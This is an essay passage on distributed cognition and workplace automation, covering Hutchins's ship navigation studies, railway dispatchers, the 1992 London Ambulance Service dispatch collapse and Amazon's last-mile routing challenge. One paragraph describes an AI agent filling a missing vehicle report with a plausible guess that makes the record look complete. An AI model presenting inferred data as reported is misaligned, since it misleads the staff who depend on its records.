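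For her main study, Suchman filmed pairs of new users trying to operate a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had given the system a plan for each copying job, and it treated whatever the users did as a step in that plan. But it could detect only actions that changed the machine's state, such as a button press or an opened cover. It had no access to what the users told each other about what they were trying to do. When they pressed the right button for the wrong reason, the system simply gave the next instruction, and they often could not tell that anything had gone wrong. An AI agent that follows a workplace only through its software has much the same limitation.

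Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes a navigation team whose usual procedure stopped working when the gyrocompass failed as the ship entered harbour. Sights no longer gave true directions, so the team had to calculate each one by hand, adding the bearing relative to the ship's bow, the ship's magnetic heading and two corrections for magnetic error. The members tried various orders of work and divisions of labour until they settled into a stable arrangement that none of them had designed.

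Workers often follow set procedures rather than improvise. Hutchins made more than 100 flights as a cockpit observer and never saw a crew fail to compute and set its approach speeds. Airlines and regulators prescribe nearly all of that routine, but the procedure doesn't specify whether a pilot reads one speed at a time or holds several in mind before setting the bugs that mark them on the airspeed indicator. How much a plan leaves to the worker varies a great deal between jobs, and people can find out how much only by watching the work.

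### Replacing the plotter with an agent

Suppose the Navy replaces the Palau's plotter with an AI agent. The agent has a digital chart but receives only the written log, which gives the time, landmark names, bearings and depth. The table lists the predicted consequences, based on the studies above.

| What the human plotter did | What happens with the agent | What others must now supply |
|---|---|---|
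| Turned bearings into a position | Survives, and is probably faster | Nothing |
| Noticed when the three lines met badly | Survives | Somebody to receive the warning |
| Compared the measured depth with the chart | Survives | Nothing |
| Heard each figure as well as reading it | Disappears | The recorder must read the written figure back to the bearing taker |
| Guessed why a bearing was bad | Mostly disappears | The recorder must note haze, hesitation or a new sailor at the sight |
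| Helped to choose landmarks that were in view | Survives in part, since the chart doesn't show what a passing ship hides | The bearing takers must report blocked views |
| Drew the position where others could see and question it | Disappears unless the crew adds a display | The navigator must ask for the position, or someone must plot it |
| Corrected and taught novices | Disappears | The navigator or the recorder must make time for it |

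The functions that survive are those a job description would probably list. Most of the others depend on the plotter being in the room, and a company that measured only the accuracy of finished positions might not notice their loss until an error got through. Other losses are subtler. Hutchins proposes in *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation* that a team adapts well to disturbances partly because of how its members use their bodies, and the log doesn't record gestures made over a chart.

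If the recorder hears 237 and writes 273, a human plotter who heard the bearing called out may still draw the right line. The agent has only the wrong figure, but it could probably catch the error because the resulting position would be implausibly far from the last one. A one-degree error would be harder to catch. The agent would get a slightly larger triangle and couldn't tell whether someone had misread the scale or miswritten the number. It could ask for new bearings, but if the team waited three minutes for the next round, a ship moving at ten knots would travel half a nautical mile in that time.

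The navigator can supervise plotting because he once did it. If an agent takes over the plotting, later navigators will have taken bearings and kept the log, but they will have to judge the agent's work without ever having plotted under pressure. This loss of experience would take years to show, so a month-long trial would not detect it.

The change could also improve the team. Some ships have an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches for errors. Seifert and Hutchins point out that the evaluator's skill is then not available for the work itself. If an agent did the plotting, a ship could have an evaluator without taking a skilled person away from that work, provided that the Navy kept the former plotter on the bridge. If the Navy removed the plotter to save a salary, the ship would lose most of what is in the lower half of the table.

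### Whether the theory predicts anything

Button (1997), in *Book Review*, argues against Hutchins that explaining the table takes a good description of the bridge, not a theory of cognition. Button, who worked at Xerox's European research centre, admired the description of navigation but thought that a reader could remove all the talk of computation and representation without harming it. He argued that sociologists already had accounts of how people coordinate a division of labour, and that Hutchins had not shown what cognitive science added. He also thought that cognitive science was wrong to model the mind as a computer, so extending the model to groups would spread the mistake.

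Hutchins gives a partial reply at the end of the cockpit paper, where he writes that one of a theory's main jobs is to help people look in the right places for answers. That standard is modest, since a good checklist would also meet it. A better reply is that the theory has produced claims that could be shown to be false. Seifert and Hutchins argued that bearing takers miss errors because their instrument shows only part of the compass, and that a display of the full circle would help them notice an implausible reading. Someone could test this by fitting the display on half the ships and comparing error counts. The table's predictions could also be shown to be false. If teams with a log-only agent catch as many copying errors as before, without any new reading back, the view of overlapping knowledge behind the table is wrong on that point.

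Hutchins also simulated groups of small neural networks to study how patterns of communication change what a group can do. The networks exchanged information as they tried to interpret a situation, and he found that more communication was not always better. When the networks influenced one another strongly from the start, they could all settle on an interpretation that fitted the evidence badly. He could not have found this by describing one ship's bridge, but a simulation this simple cannot show how often real crews do the same.

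Button is probably right that most of the book's observations would hold without the cognitive vocabulary. But the vocabulary is useful to someone about to replace a person with a machine, because it describes people, papers and instruments in the same terms. A planner can ask what information reaches each one, what it changes and who can see the result. That includes things a staffing chart would leave out, such as an orange marker on a dial.

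### Whether an agent could join such a system

The agent in the thought experiment had very poor access, but real agents can have cameras, shared notes and messaging. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) applies related ideas to AI. It argues that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability have come from changes around the model rather than in it. Stored memory, written skills and fixed formats for communicating with other software take over work that the model would otherwise have to redo each time. In the paper's example, a shopping list lets a person recognise what to buy instead of recalling it, much as a speed bug saves a pilot from having to remember a number. The paper leaves aside the stronger philosophical claims about where a mind ends and treats the boundary between an agent and its environment as a design choice.

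They explain how an agent can benefit from external memory, but an agent needs more than that to join a team. Both pilots can see the speed card, and either can notice if it is the wrong one. An agent's memory store is often a file that nobody on the shift opens. If it contains a false note about bay 2 in the warehouse, the packer who could correct it may never see it. To work like the speed card, the notes would have to be somewhere staff already look, in words they would use, and staff would have to be able to change them.

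What an agent can pick up through cameras and microphones depends on the site. Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher (2026), in *Channels and Substrates*, use distributed cognition to model how people exchange information with several devices and with each other. They treat voice, gaze, gesture and touch as channels, and ask whether each is available, suitable and preferable in a particular setting. Gestures may work on a factory floor, for instance, but not while the worker is holding tools. The same test could apply to an agent's microphones. A microphone in a loading bay might pick up mostly engine noise. One in the break room would pick up speech more clearly, but technicians might stop telling stories about failed repairs if their employer's software were listening.

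Access is also only one of the conditions for catching an error. The San Francisco shop's agent had cameras but still left its opening weekend unstaffed, and Claudius sold Coke Zero despite a customer's message. An agent might do well on attention, since it can watch a log all night without tiring, but only if someone has set it up to check. Its knowledge would come mainly from text, not from years in the junior jobs. Its different perspective could help, because it might notice patterns across hundreds of shifts that nobody on a single shift would see.

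Information also has to flow from the agent to the workers. When a controller on the Underground phoned a driver, the assistant heard the call. If an agent sends the driver a private message instead, the assistant hears nothing, however good the agent's cameras are. The warehouse agent could post its bay assignments on a screen beside the gate an hour before each lorry is due, so the packer has time to object.

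## What dispatchers do that procedures and dispatch software leave out

Dispatchers decide which vehicle, crew or train goes where, and when. On paper, they simply take a request, find the nearest suitable vehicle and send it. In October 1992, the London Ambulance Service handed most of that decision to software in a single morning. The attempt failed within two days, and the official inquiry recorded in detail what the control room had lost. A study of American railway dispatchers, who did much of their work by voice radio, helps explain that loss.

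### Listening to calls meant for someone else

A railway dispatcher assigns track to trains and to maintenance crews, and keeps the two apart. *Understanding How Railroad Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains*, a 1999 conference paper by Roth, Malsch and colleagues, examined how experienced dispatchers do this. The US Federal Railroad Administration sponsored the study to learn how replacing some voice radio with digital messages would affect safety. Two observers sat beside eight dispatchers at a centre that mainly handled passenger trains, and asked questions when work was quiet. The researchers then interviewed experienced staff, watched dispatchers at a freight centre to see whether the findings held there, and returned to the first centre to check them.

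If every train ran on time, a dispatcher's job would be routine, because the timetable fixes which track each train uses and where trains pass each other. Late trains, unscheduled trains, track faults and repair crews who need time on the line make it difficult. Passenger trains had to keep within five minutes of schedule, so a dispatcher needed to know about a delay well before the train arrived. A wall display showed the trains in the centre's own territory. To follow trains further away, dispatchers listened to the radio, an open channel on which they could hear other people's conversations.

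Many of the remarks that dispatchers found useful were meant for other people. When a conductor told the driver "OK out of New London", a dispatcher who overheard it could work out from the timetable how late the train was. A driver's conversation with the mechanical department gave dispatchers early notice that a locomotive would need replacing. In one case, a dispatcher heard a flagman, who protects a track crew from trains, tell the crew it was "OK to come out of the lot at Endels". Endels was on the far side of a track still open to trains, and the flagman had asked for protection on a different track. Nobody on the track had noticed the mistake, so nobody there could have reported it. The dispatcher set signals to stop oncoming trains and then called the flagman.

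Dispatchers also passed on information before anyone asked for it. They told the neighbouring dispatcher which track a train would arrive on. If two trains were coming, they asked which one the neighbour wanted first, a choice that an inexperienced dispatcher might not know to offer. If a late train left a gap, they called a maintenance crew they knew was waiting for time on the track.

The open channel was overloaded, and reading long authorisations aloud and repeating them back took time and caused errors. A radio channel carrying data could hold about twenty times as much information as one carrying voice. But if only the addressee received each message, dispatchers would lose the early warnings they got from overhearing messages meant for others. Roth and colleagues pointed out that digital messages don't have to be private, since a system could show them to everyone they might concern.

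The researchers describe what dispatchers do, but they didn't count how often overhearing prevented a delay or an accident, and they didn't compare these centres with one that had no open channel. The Endels case shows that the habit can prevent a serious accident, but not how much it helps on an ordinary day.

### Skilled work that looks easy

A written description of a railway dispatcher's job would cover assigning track and setting signals, but would probably leave out eavesdropping. Safety researchers call the job as procedures and designers describe it "work as imagined", and the job as workers do it "work as done". On the railways, the difference was large. According to Roth and colleagues, the industry didn't widely recognise that dispatchers planned with people elsewhere, so it didn't explicitly train them to do it.

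Good dispatchers make this difference hard to see. If a dispatcher hears of a delay early and changes the plan, the other trains run on time and nothing in the record shows that they were at risk. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) describes the same pattern in many kinds of work. People responsible for the results work around the awkward parts of new technology, and their adjustments hide the difficulties from designers and from reviewers who later blame failures on human error. The general idea, that well-adapted work looks easier than it is, is known as Woods's law of fluency.

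The law has a weakness as a scientific claim, because work can count as hard whether it looks hard or easy. A fairer test is to take away what skilled workers rely on and see whether performance drops. Few employers would agree to such an experiment, but the London Ambulance Service accidentally ran something close to one.

### Why software does not simply take a dispatcher's place

David Woods and Erik Hollnagel founded the field of cognitive systems engineering in the early 1980s, after operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had misunderstood what was happening inside the plant. The field's basic unit is the joint cognitive system. *Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) explains that Hollnagel and Woods define this as a person or an intelligent device combined with other people or devices, or with the objects and rules they use in their work. An ambulance control room,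 with its staff, radios, paper forms and time limits, is one example. The idea is close to Hutchins's view of a ship's navigation team, but cognitive systems engineers mainly want to design such systems as well as describe them. They argue that studying the people, tools and surroundings separately and then combining the results can't explain the work.

If that is right, replacing one member changes the jobs of the others. Woods gives the name "Substitution Myth" to the opposite belief, that a machine can take over a person's task and improve the results without changing anything else. He also argues that organisations use any spare capacity to demand more work at a faster pace. He cites a review of military equipment from the 1991 Gulf War. Designers had meant the equipment to lighten the operators' work, but commanders used it to ask more of them. Similarly, if a dispatch program saves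 a minute per call, managers may give each dispatcher more calls, which leaves less time to notice that something is wrong.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the work left to people in factories and aircraft where a computer handles normal operation and a person steps in when something goes wrong. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest. The remaining tasks may have little to do with each other. They are also likely to include the hardest parts of the job, and the operator now gets less practice at the easier parts.

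Bainbridge gives three reasons why an operator may then be unable to step in. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched the machine for a year may handle it like a beginner. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. People who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. And even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

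Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the company installed it because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can. At best, they can judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

She cites evidence that automation can help as well as hurt. One study found that people controlled a simple process better by hand, but that an autopilot improved results in a cockpit simulator, where there was much more to do. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply her idea to their own profession, whose main methods are training, procedures, design and automation. Any of these can make a problem worse if it is based on a misunderstanding of the work. In London, managers misunderstood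 how ambulance crews and controllers worked.

### London's control room before the change

In the early 1990s the London Ambulance Service served 6.8 million residents across about 600 square miles. It had about 300 emergency ambulances and received between 1,300 and 1,600 emergency calls a day. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes how the control room had handled these calls on paper.

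A control assistant answered the call, wrote the details on a form and looked up the address in a map book. A conveyor belt took the form to a collection point, where a colleague checked for duplicate calls and passed it to one of three resource allocators, each responsible for one division of London. The allocator chose an ambulance using an "activation box", which held a form for each vehicle. A radio operator reported where the vehicles were and what they were doing. A despatcher then telephoned the ambulance station, or the radio operator called the crew if it was already on the road. The national standard allowed three minutes for the whole process.

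Everyone who gave evidence to the inquiry considered the paper system inefficient. Looking up addresses was slow, staff relied on memory to spot duplicates, and when a caller rang back, an assistant often had to leave the desk to ask an allocator about the ambulance. The inquiry also counted it as a fault that information on vehicles came partly from "allocators' intuition". Intuition was a slow way to keep track of 300 ambulances, but it let an allocator doubt a form that showed an ambulance still at a hospital when it had probably left.

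Crews and stations also made some of the decisions. A station could choose which of its ambulances went to a call, and crews sometimes took a different vehicle from the one assigned. Managers thought these habits were outdated and bad for the service. The inquiry found that the habits were real and that the new system could barely cope with them, but it didn't measure whether stations chose better than a central allocator would have.

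### What the new system needed to be true

The managers wanted to automate nearly everything, more than any other emergency service in the UK had attempted. Software would propose the nearest available ambulance, and if it could arrive within eleven minutes, the call taker could accept the proposal and send the ambulance. A human allocator would handle only the remaining cases. A tracking system would report each vehicle's position, and crews would report their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the cab.

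This could work only if, almost without fail, the tracking system gave the right position, the radio network carried every message, and crews pressed the right buttons in the right order and drove the vehicle the software had assigned. The inquiry summed up the main flaw as a need for "near perfect input information in an imperfect world".

A rough calculation with invented error rates shows why small faults mattered. Suppose each job needs three status reports, and each report arrives correctly 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three will be right in about 94 per cent of jobs (0.98³). At 1,500 calls a day, about 88 jobs would leave a wrong record, nearly four an hour. If staff can correct four records an hour, the number of wrong ones stays small, but if they can correct only two, it grows by about two an hour, and each wrong record makes the next allocation a little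 more likely to be wrong.

The service had plenty of warning, because it introduced parts of the system in different divisions from January 1992 and these trials exposed many faults. An error in a formula caused the software to miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. Radio channels became overloaded at shift changes. When a crew took a different vehicle from the one assigned, the system produced an "exception message", which staff had to deal with by hand.

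During the trials, each division's allocator worked with a radio operator and a despatcher, and had paper copies of the calls. These teams could correct a vehicle's status and override the system's bad proposals. Their corrections probably made it look more reliable than it was, much as the law of fluency would predict.

Ambulance crews had little say in the design, partly because their unions were at first reluctant to let them take part. Don Page, who led the inquiry, criticised management for not listening to what staff had observed, according to Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993), a catalogue entry for a radio interview. Managers expected the software to end the stations' old habits. The inquiry called this belief "misguided or naive", because a crew that disliked an assignment could still send another vehicle or fail to report its status.

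### How wrong data fed on itself

At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October 1992, the service switched to full automation. It removed the paper records and activation boxes, rearranged the control room and merged the three divisions into one operation for all of London. Staff could use only the allocations the software proposed. Allocators no longer worked beside the radio operators, who had told them much of what they knew about the crews.

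At first, calls were few and staff kept up with the errors. As calls increased, the software had more ambulance positions and statuses wrong, and the allocators could spot and correct fewer of them. The software then sent several ambulances to one incident, or failed to send the closest ambulance. That left fewer ambulances for the next call, so the software had to search further away, and those calculations took longer.

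Other faults added to the delay. If a crew's status reports did not arrive in the right order, the job went back on the list of calls needing attention, even though an ambulance was already dealing with it. Errors also generated exception messages, and messages that nobody dealt with generated more. As the lists grew, entries scrolled off the top of the screen and the system slowed down. At one stage staff cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

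People outside the control room unintentionally made the problem worse. Crews arrived late and met angry members of the public. The inquiry thought the crews' frustration may have led them to press buttons in the wrong order more often, or to take other vehicles, which put more errors into the records. Patients who had waited too long rang again, and their calls held up new ones. The average wait for an answer peaked at around ten minutes. The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* reported that some calls disappeared and some ambulances took several hours to arrive.

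On 26 October managers told staff to keep voice communication to a minimum, and more assignments then reached crews successfully as data. But without voice contact nobody corrected the wrong or duplicate assignments, and the inquiry concluded that this cancelled out the benefit. This resembles the railway researchers' warning about private messages.

The health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament two days later that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the breakdown (Hansard, 1992), but the inquiry found otherwise. The service carried fewer emergency patients on each of those days than its daily average for October. After allowing for the unusual number of repeat calls, it received only about 6 per cent more calls than average. Most of the apparent surge came from duplicate calls and people ringing to ask where their ambulance was.

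### Separating lost knowledge from ordinary faults

Much of the failure had simpler causes than managers throwing away their dispatchers' know-how. The inquiry found that the service had set an impossible timetable and ignored advice about it. The service had given the software work to a small firm with no experience of similar systems, part of a consortium whose bid was about £700,000 below the next one. On the day of the switch, 81 known problems were still open, including two that the service itself had classed as severe, and nobody had tested the complete system under a full load.

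The table sorts the main faults by whether staff's knowledge of the work could have prevented them.

| What went wrong | Main cause | Could staff's knowledge have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Crews used vehicles that the software had not assigned | The design left little room for an established habit | Yes, crews could have explained the habit to the designers |
| Wrong positions and statuses stayed in the records | Allocators had lost their paper, their boxes and their radio colleagues | Yes, they had corrected such errors during the trials |
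| Radio channels became overloaded | Nobody had calculated the extra traffic | Partly, since staff had met the congestion in trials |
| Telephones went unanswered | Too few call takers, and many repeat calls | Only in part, because the room also needed more people |
| The software missed every 53rd vehicle | An error in a formula | No, although staff might have noticed a missing vehicle |
| The supplier was out of its depth | The choice of a cheap bid and the timetable | No |

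A second failure, on 4 November, was due entirely to ordinary faults. A programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time staff sent out a vehicle. After three weeks the memory ran out, and the system stopped shortly after two in the morning. The standby server didn't take over, because the supplier had never set it up for the partly manual arrangement then in use. Staff listened to the voice recordings to check that they had lost no calls, and went back to paper.

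Managers had repeatedly blamed crews for deliberately misusing the equipment. The inquiry found no direct evidence of this, but thought that some misuse had probably occurred and was at most one of many causes. Crews did have reasons to dislike the system. It sent them further and further from their home stations, into districts they didn't know, which is a sound objection if they might lose their way. It also lengthened their drive home at the end of a shift, which matters to crews but not to patients. Their complaints could reflect both local knowledge and self-interest, and the inquiry's evidence doesn't separate the two.

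Comparing three periods in which much the same software ran gives better evidence of how much the allocators' work mattered. Before 26 October, it ran with human allocators and paper, with mixed but tolerable results. On 26 and 27 October, it ran without them and the service broke down. The old arrangement returned on the afternoon of the 27th and worked reasonably well until the crash a week later. The inquiry found that nobody had made relevant changes to the computer system in the weeks before the 26 October switch, and that the system "did what it had been designed to do".

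That is close to the test that the law of fluency needs, but removing the allocators' paper was not the only change. The service had also merged the divisions and moved people to unfamiliar desks, and afterwards it put more call takers on each shift, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The comparison still shows that the control room depended on work that the designers had planned to do without.

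The regional health authority that commissioned the inquiry was also responsible for overseeing the ambulance service, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, the report criticises the authority for accepting "fairly bland assurances" that the problems would be solved.

### What successful dispatch systems did differently

The inquiry found the ideas behind the London system sound and thought that a full version could work one day. Staff had already found the system useful for taking calls and for finding addresses in its electronic gazetteer, even though both features had faults.

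Other British ambulance services had computerised more slowly, making sure each stage worked before starting the next. Some began with call taking, and some of those then added maps of vehicle locations. By 1993 they were considering software that would propose which ambulance to send. London had looked at the systems used in Surrey, Oxford and the West Midlands and rejected them all because managers believed London was different. They were probably right about its size and radio conditions, but those differences were also a reason to try out a new system more cautiously.

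South West Thames Regional Health Authority's inquiry proposed that London follow a similar path, which might take up to four years:

1. Call takers use the computer and gazetteer, and printers produce a paper record of each incident for the allocators.
2. Allocators see vehicle positions and statuses on screen, but still choose the ambulance themselves. They pass the choice to a radio operator, who announces it on an open channel.
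3. Data messages to the vehicles replace voice, and the software begins to suggest ambulances. Call takers may send one themselves only when everyone has complete confidence in the suggestions, and only if it is close to the incident.

The second stage included an open channel so that a crew about to become free nearby could hear the call and offer to take it. Like the railway dispatchers, the crew would be using information addressed to someone else. The order of the stages also gives allocators time to find errors in the records before anything depends on those records alone. The inquiry team wanted allocation by call takers and the merging of the divisions left until last, and doubted whether merging them would ever be worthwhile.

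London did eventually run on computer-aided dispatch. By 2017 the service was receiving 1.6 million calls a year, according to London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017). So the failure of 1992 doesn't prove that dispatch in a large city needs paper forms and an allocator's memory. Introducing the system in stages may not explain the later success, because computers and radio networks had improved a great deal in 25 years and the service had received more money. Hansard (1994) records a further £14.8 million for it in 1994–95 alone, nearly ten times the cost of the 1992 system.

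The 2017 outage also shows that dispatchers may have to work without the computer at short notice. The staff who went back to paper at two in the morning in 1992 had used it for years, and few calls came in at that hour. Bainbridge's argument suggests that working without the computer gets harder as the system becomes more reliable, because fewer of the people on shift have ever done it. By 2017 the ambulance service had several layers of contingency plans, often involving other ambulance services. Such plans can provide extra people and equipment, but staff still have to practise them.

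### Putting a language model in the dispatcher's chair

A dispatch system built around a language model could avoid some of London's problems. The 1992 software accepted a crew's status only as button presses. An agent could use a radio message such as "ours won't start, we've taken the other one" to correct both vehicles' records. It could also monitor every radio channel at once and check each remark against the list of closed tracks, which might catch a mistake like the one at Endels even when the dispatcher is busy.

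Woods drew a contrast, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener, between machines that are literal-minded and cut off from the world, and people who are sensitive to context and have a stake in the outcome. Language models are not very literal-minded, but an agent that knows the fleet only through messages and databases is still cut off from the world. If an ambulance enters a radio black spot, a better grasp of language won't help the agent locate it.

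An agent could make a missing report harder to notice. In London, an exception message was a nuisance, but it alerted staff that a record needed attention. An agent might instead fill the gap with a plausible guess, as the agent in the Stockholm café did when it drew a street it had never seen. Even if the guess were wrong, the record would look complete, so nobody would have a reason to check it. A dispatch agent should therefore mark which positions come from reports and which it inferred, and show how old each report is.

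The usual safeguard is to have a person watch the agent, but Bainbridge's objections apply to this almost unchanged. The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her paper to office work, where AI agents typically do the work while a person monitors them and may step in. A dispatcher who approves an agent's choices all day faces the same difficulty as the plant operator in Bainbridge's paper, and at a busy hour has only seconds for each choice. Amazon's engineer, who followed bad advice that an agent took from an old wiki page, presumably had longer. Dispatchers are more likely to monitor the agent well if they still do some of the dispatching themselves, for example for one district or one hour of each shift.

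These predictions are based on older systems, not on findings from dispatch rooms that use language models. Control rooms and haulage firms that use such agents could check them by logging every case in which the agent's record of a vehicle differed from what the crew said, who noticed the difference, and how long the correction took. If the number of uncorrected differences rises through a busy morning, the control room is developing the same problem as London's.

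## What delivery drivers know that route planning leaves out

Ambulance crews in London sometimes took a different vehicle from the one the software had assigned. Delivery drivers can make a similar choice at every stop, because software usually gives them an order but lets them change it. Delivery companies record the order drivers follow, so researchers have thousands of routes to study, and several groups have tried to extract drivers' local knowledge from them. The main difficulty is that the routes also reflect the instructions the drivers received.

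### What the planner calculates

A route planner starts with a list of stops and a matrix, a table of the estimated travel time from each stop to every other. Let c_ij be the time from stop i to stop j, and let x_ij be 1 if the van drives straight from i to j and 0 if it does not. The planner looks for the route with the smallest total

Σ c_ij x_ij,

summed over all pairs of stops. The van must enter and leave each stop once, and the whole route must form a single loop from the depot. Mathematicians call this the travelling salesman problem.

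Computers are good at ordering the stops on a delivery round. Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, calculated the fastest possible order for 1,107 real Amazon routes with about 147 stops each, taking an average of 142 seconds per route on one processor core. If the fastest order on paper is a bad one on the road, the travel-time matrix probably lacks something that matters.

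Drivers can often supply what a matrix of travel times leaves out. *Just Passing Through* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun) quotes an Amazon blog post that mentions roads that are hard to navigate, bad traffic, places to park and stops that are convenient to serve together. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) adds that drivers may avoid streets near schools in the morning and visit offices when somebody is there to take the parcel. A matrix can include some of this. Amazon's travel times are averages of past journeys, so they reflect a road that is always slow but mostly hide a delay that happens only when school starts.

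Suppose a van has several stops, one of them a shop with a loading bay. The planner's route takes 62 minutes and reaches the bay near the end. The driver knows that the shop's staff sometimes close the bay early, so she goes there first, and her route takes 70 minutes. If the bay closes early on a day when she follows the planner's route, she has to return later, which takes another 25 minutes.

| | Planner's order | Driver's order |
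|---|---|---|
| Time according to the matrix | 62 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Return to the closed bay | 25 minutes | None |
| Actual time | 87 minutes | 70 minutes |

The driver finished in 70 minutes using her own order of stops. The planner estimated 62 minutes for its route, but that route would have taken 87. A manager who checked the records would find only the 62 and the 70, and would conclude that her order was 8 minutes slower when it was actually 17 minutes faster.

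Her order is not faster every day. If the bay closes early with probability p, the planner's order takes 62 + 25p minutes on average, which exceeds the 70 minutes hers takes only when p is above 0.32, or about one day in three. If the bay closes early once a fortnight, she should follow the plan unless she has some sign that it will close early that day. If it always closed at the same early hour, someone could enter that hour as a delivery window and the software would find her order.

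### How often drivers change the order, and why

In 2018 Li and Phillips, two students at MIT, compared the planned and actual order of stops on 55,525 routes, using a year of data from a large soft-drinks company in Mexico and the United States. Crews changed the order on 75.1 per cent of the routes (45.8 per cent in Mexico and 79.8 per cent in the United States). This is the share of routes with at least one change, although other researchers have cited it as three in four deliveries. On the routes with changes, about 55 per cent of the legs between stops differed from the plan.

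The true rate may be somewhat lower. Li and Phillips left out depots and months with no recorded changes because they thought the entries were probably wrong. If some of those crews did follow the plan, leaving them out makes departures from it look more common than they are.

The students' poster, *Route Plan Deviations in Last-Mile Delivery* (Phillips and Li), set out to find cases where crews' local knowledge could add value. Its summary concluded that crews' changes to the planned stop order added no economic value. The changed routes were 2.6 per cent longer than planned, measured in straight lines between stops. But this measure would also count against the driver who went to the loading bay first, because the data do not include the return trip she avoided. The result therefore shows that crews did not shorten their routes, but not whether they avoided closed bays.

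Li and Phillips also tried to predict which routes crews would change. Their best model for the United States was right 84 per cent of the time, but predicting a change on every route would have been right about 80 per cent of the time. The Mexican model improved more on its baseline, with 71 per cent against 54 per cent for always predicting no change. Postcodes were among the most useful predictors, which could be because crews know particular districts well or because the planning software handles some districts badly.

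*Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing* (Dieter, Caron and Schryen, European Journal of Operational Research, 2023) distinguishes two reasons why drivers depart from a planned route. They may know about traffic or parking conditions that the planner ignores, or they may prefer a route that is worse for the company. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can measure the share of each without information on why drivers chose their routes, so they assume that many drivers share the same knowledge, while preferences vary from one driver to the next. A pattern that appears in many drivers' routes would then mostly reflect knowledge.

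Their planning method relies on this assumption. A machine-learning model first predicts the route a driver would take. An optimiser then looks for the fastest route that differs from the prediction by no more than a set limit. Loosening the limit gives the optimiser more freedom to save time but lets the plan move further from past behaviour.

The assumption can fail because drivers may share a preference. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul analysed 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai and found that couriers tended to choose a nearby next stop even when a longer drive would have shortened the whole route. The tendency was stronger in rush hour and when the courier had many parcels left. Couriers may choose nearby stops to keep a difficult routing problem manageable, and doing so requires no special knowledge of Shanghai.

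Drivers may also use the same planning software. If it gives them all the same kind of route, their routes will have a common pattern even if no driver knows anything about the area. The best evidence of this problem comes from a contest Amazon held to capture what its drivers know.

### The Amazon routing challenge

In March 2021 Amazon launched the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge with scientific support from MIT. Entrants had to write a program that would take a new set of stops and predict the order in which an experienced driver had visited them. The organisers hoped that the predictions would reflect drivers' tacit knowledge. Merchán, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, describe the data:

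- There were 6,112 training routes, which Amazon drivers had driven in 2018 around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. The data for each route include the travel times between stops, the parcels, any delivery windows and the order driven.
- Amazon labelled the quality of each training route. It rated 2,718 routes high, 3,292 medium and 102 low, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. It did not publish the exact method.
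- Most stops had a zone code, such as A-2.1E, for a planning area that Amazon had drawn up.
- The organisers kept back another 3,072 routes, all of high quality, to test the programs.

The data did not include the order that Amazon's software had originally proposed to the driver.

The contest attracted 2,285 participants and 45 final submissions. Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, give the formula that the organisers used to score each route:

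score(A, B) = SD(A, B) × ERP_norm(A, B) / ERP_e(A, B)

Here A is the driver's order and B is the program's. SD, the sequence deviation, compares only the positions of the stops in the two orders. ERP, or edit distance with real penalty, measures how much editing would turn one order into the other, with a penalty for each edit based on travel times. ERP_norm is the total penalty, calculated from normalised travel times, and ERP_e is the number of edits, so the fraction is the average penalty per edit. For example, if SD is 0.1 and twenty edits have a total penalty of 6, the score is 0.1 × 6/20 = 0.03. A perfect match scores 0, and a program's final score is its average over all the test routes.

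The formula scores a program's route by how closely it matches the driver's, even if the driver's route was poor. A program that found a better order would therefore get a worse score. This is partly why the organisers tested the programs only on routes that Amazon had rated highly.

Cook, Held and Helsgaun won the $100,000 first prize with a score of 0.0248. A team from MIT came second with 0.0353, and the third-place team scored 0.0391.

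### What the winning program learned

The winners used traditional optimisation, although the organisers had encouraged entrants to try machine learning and other methods that might outperform it. They added constraints that they had found by examining past routes. Their program repeatedly removes three or four legs from a route and reconnects the pieces differently. It keeps the new route only if it is shorter and breaks the constraints no more than the old one. The program needed 109 seconds of the twelve hours that the contest allowed for learning from the training routes.

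Most of the constraints concern the zone codes. An average route had stops in about 20 zones, and drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next. They also tended to visit the zones in the order of their codes. One driver went through A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C, like someone mowing a lawn in strips.

Cook and colleagues later improved the program and published its scores under different sets of constraints. The table covers 1,107 high-quality training routes on which the driver delivered every parcel, so its scores are not directly comparable with the contest scores.

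| How the program ordered the stops | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.915 |
| For the shortest travel time | 0.0703 |
| Also finishing each zone before the next | 0.0487 |
| Also keeping together zones with similar codes | 0.0382 |
| Also visiting those zones in code order | 0.0278 |
| Also copying the zone order of similar past routes | 0.0199 |
| In the driver's actual zone order, which a planner would not know in advance | 0.0051 |

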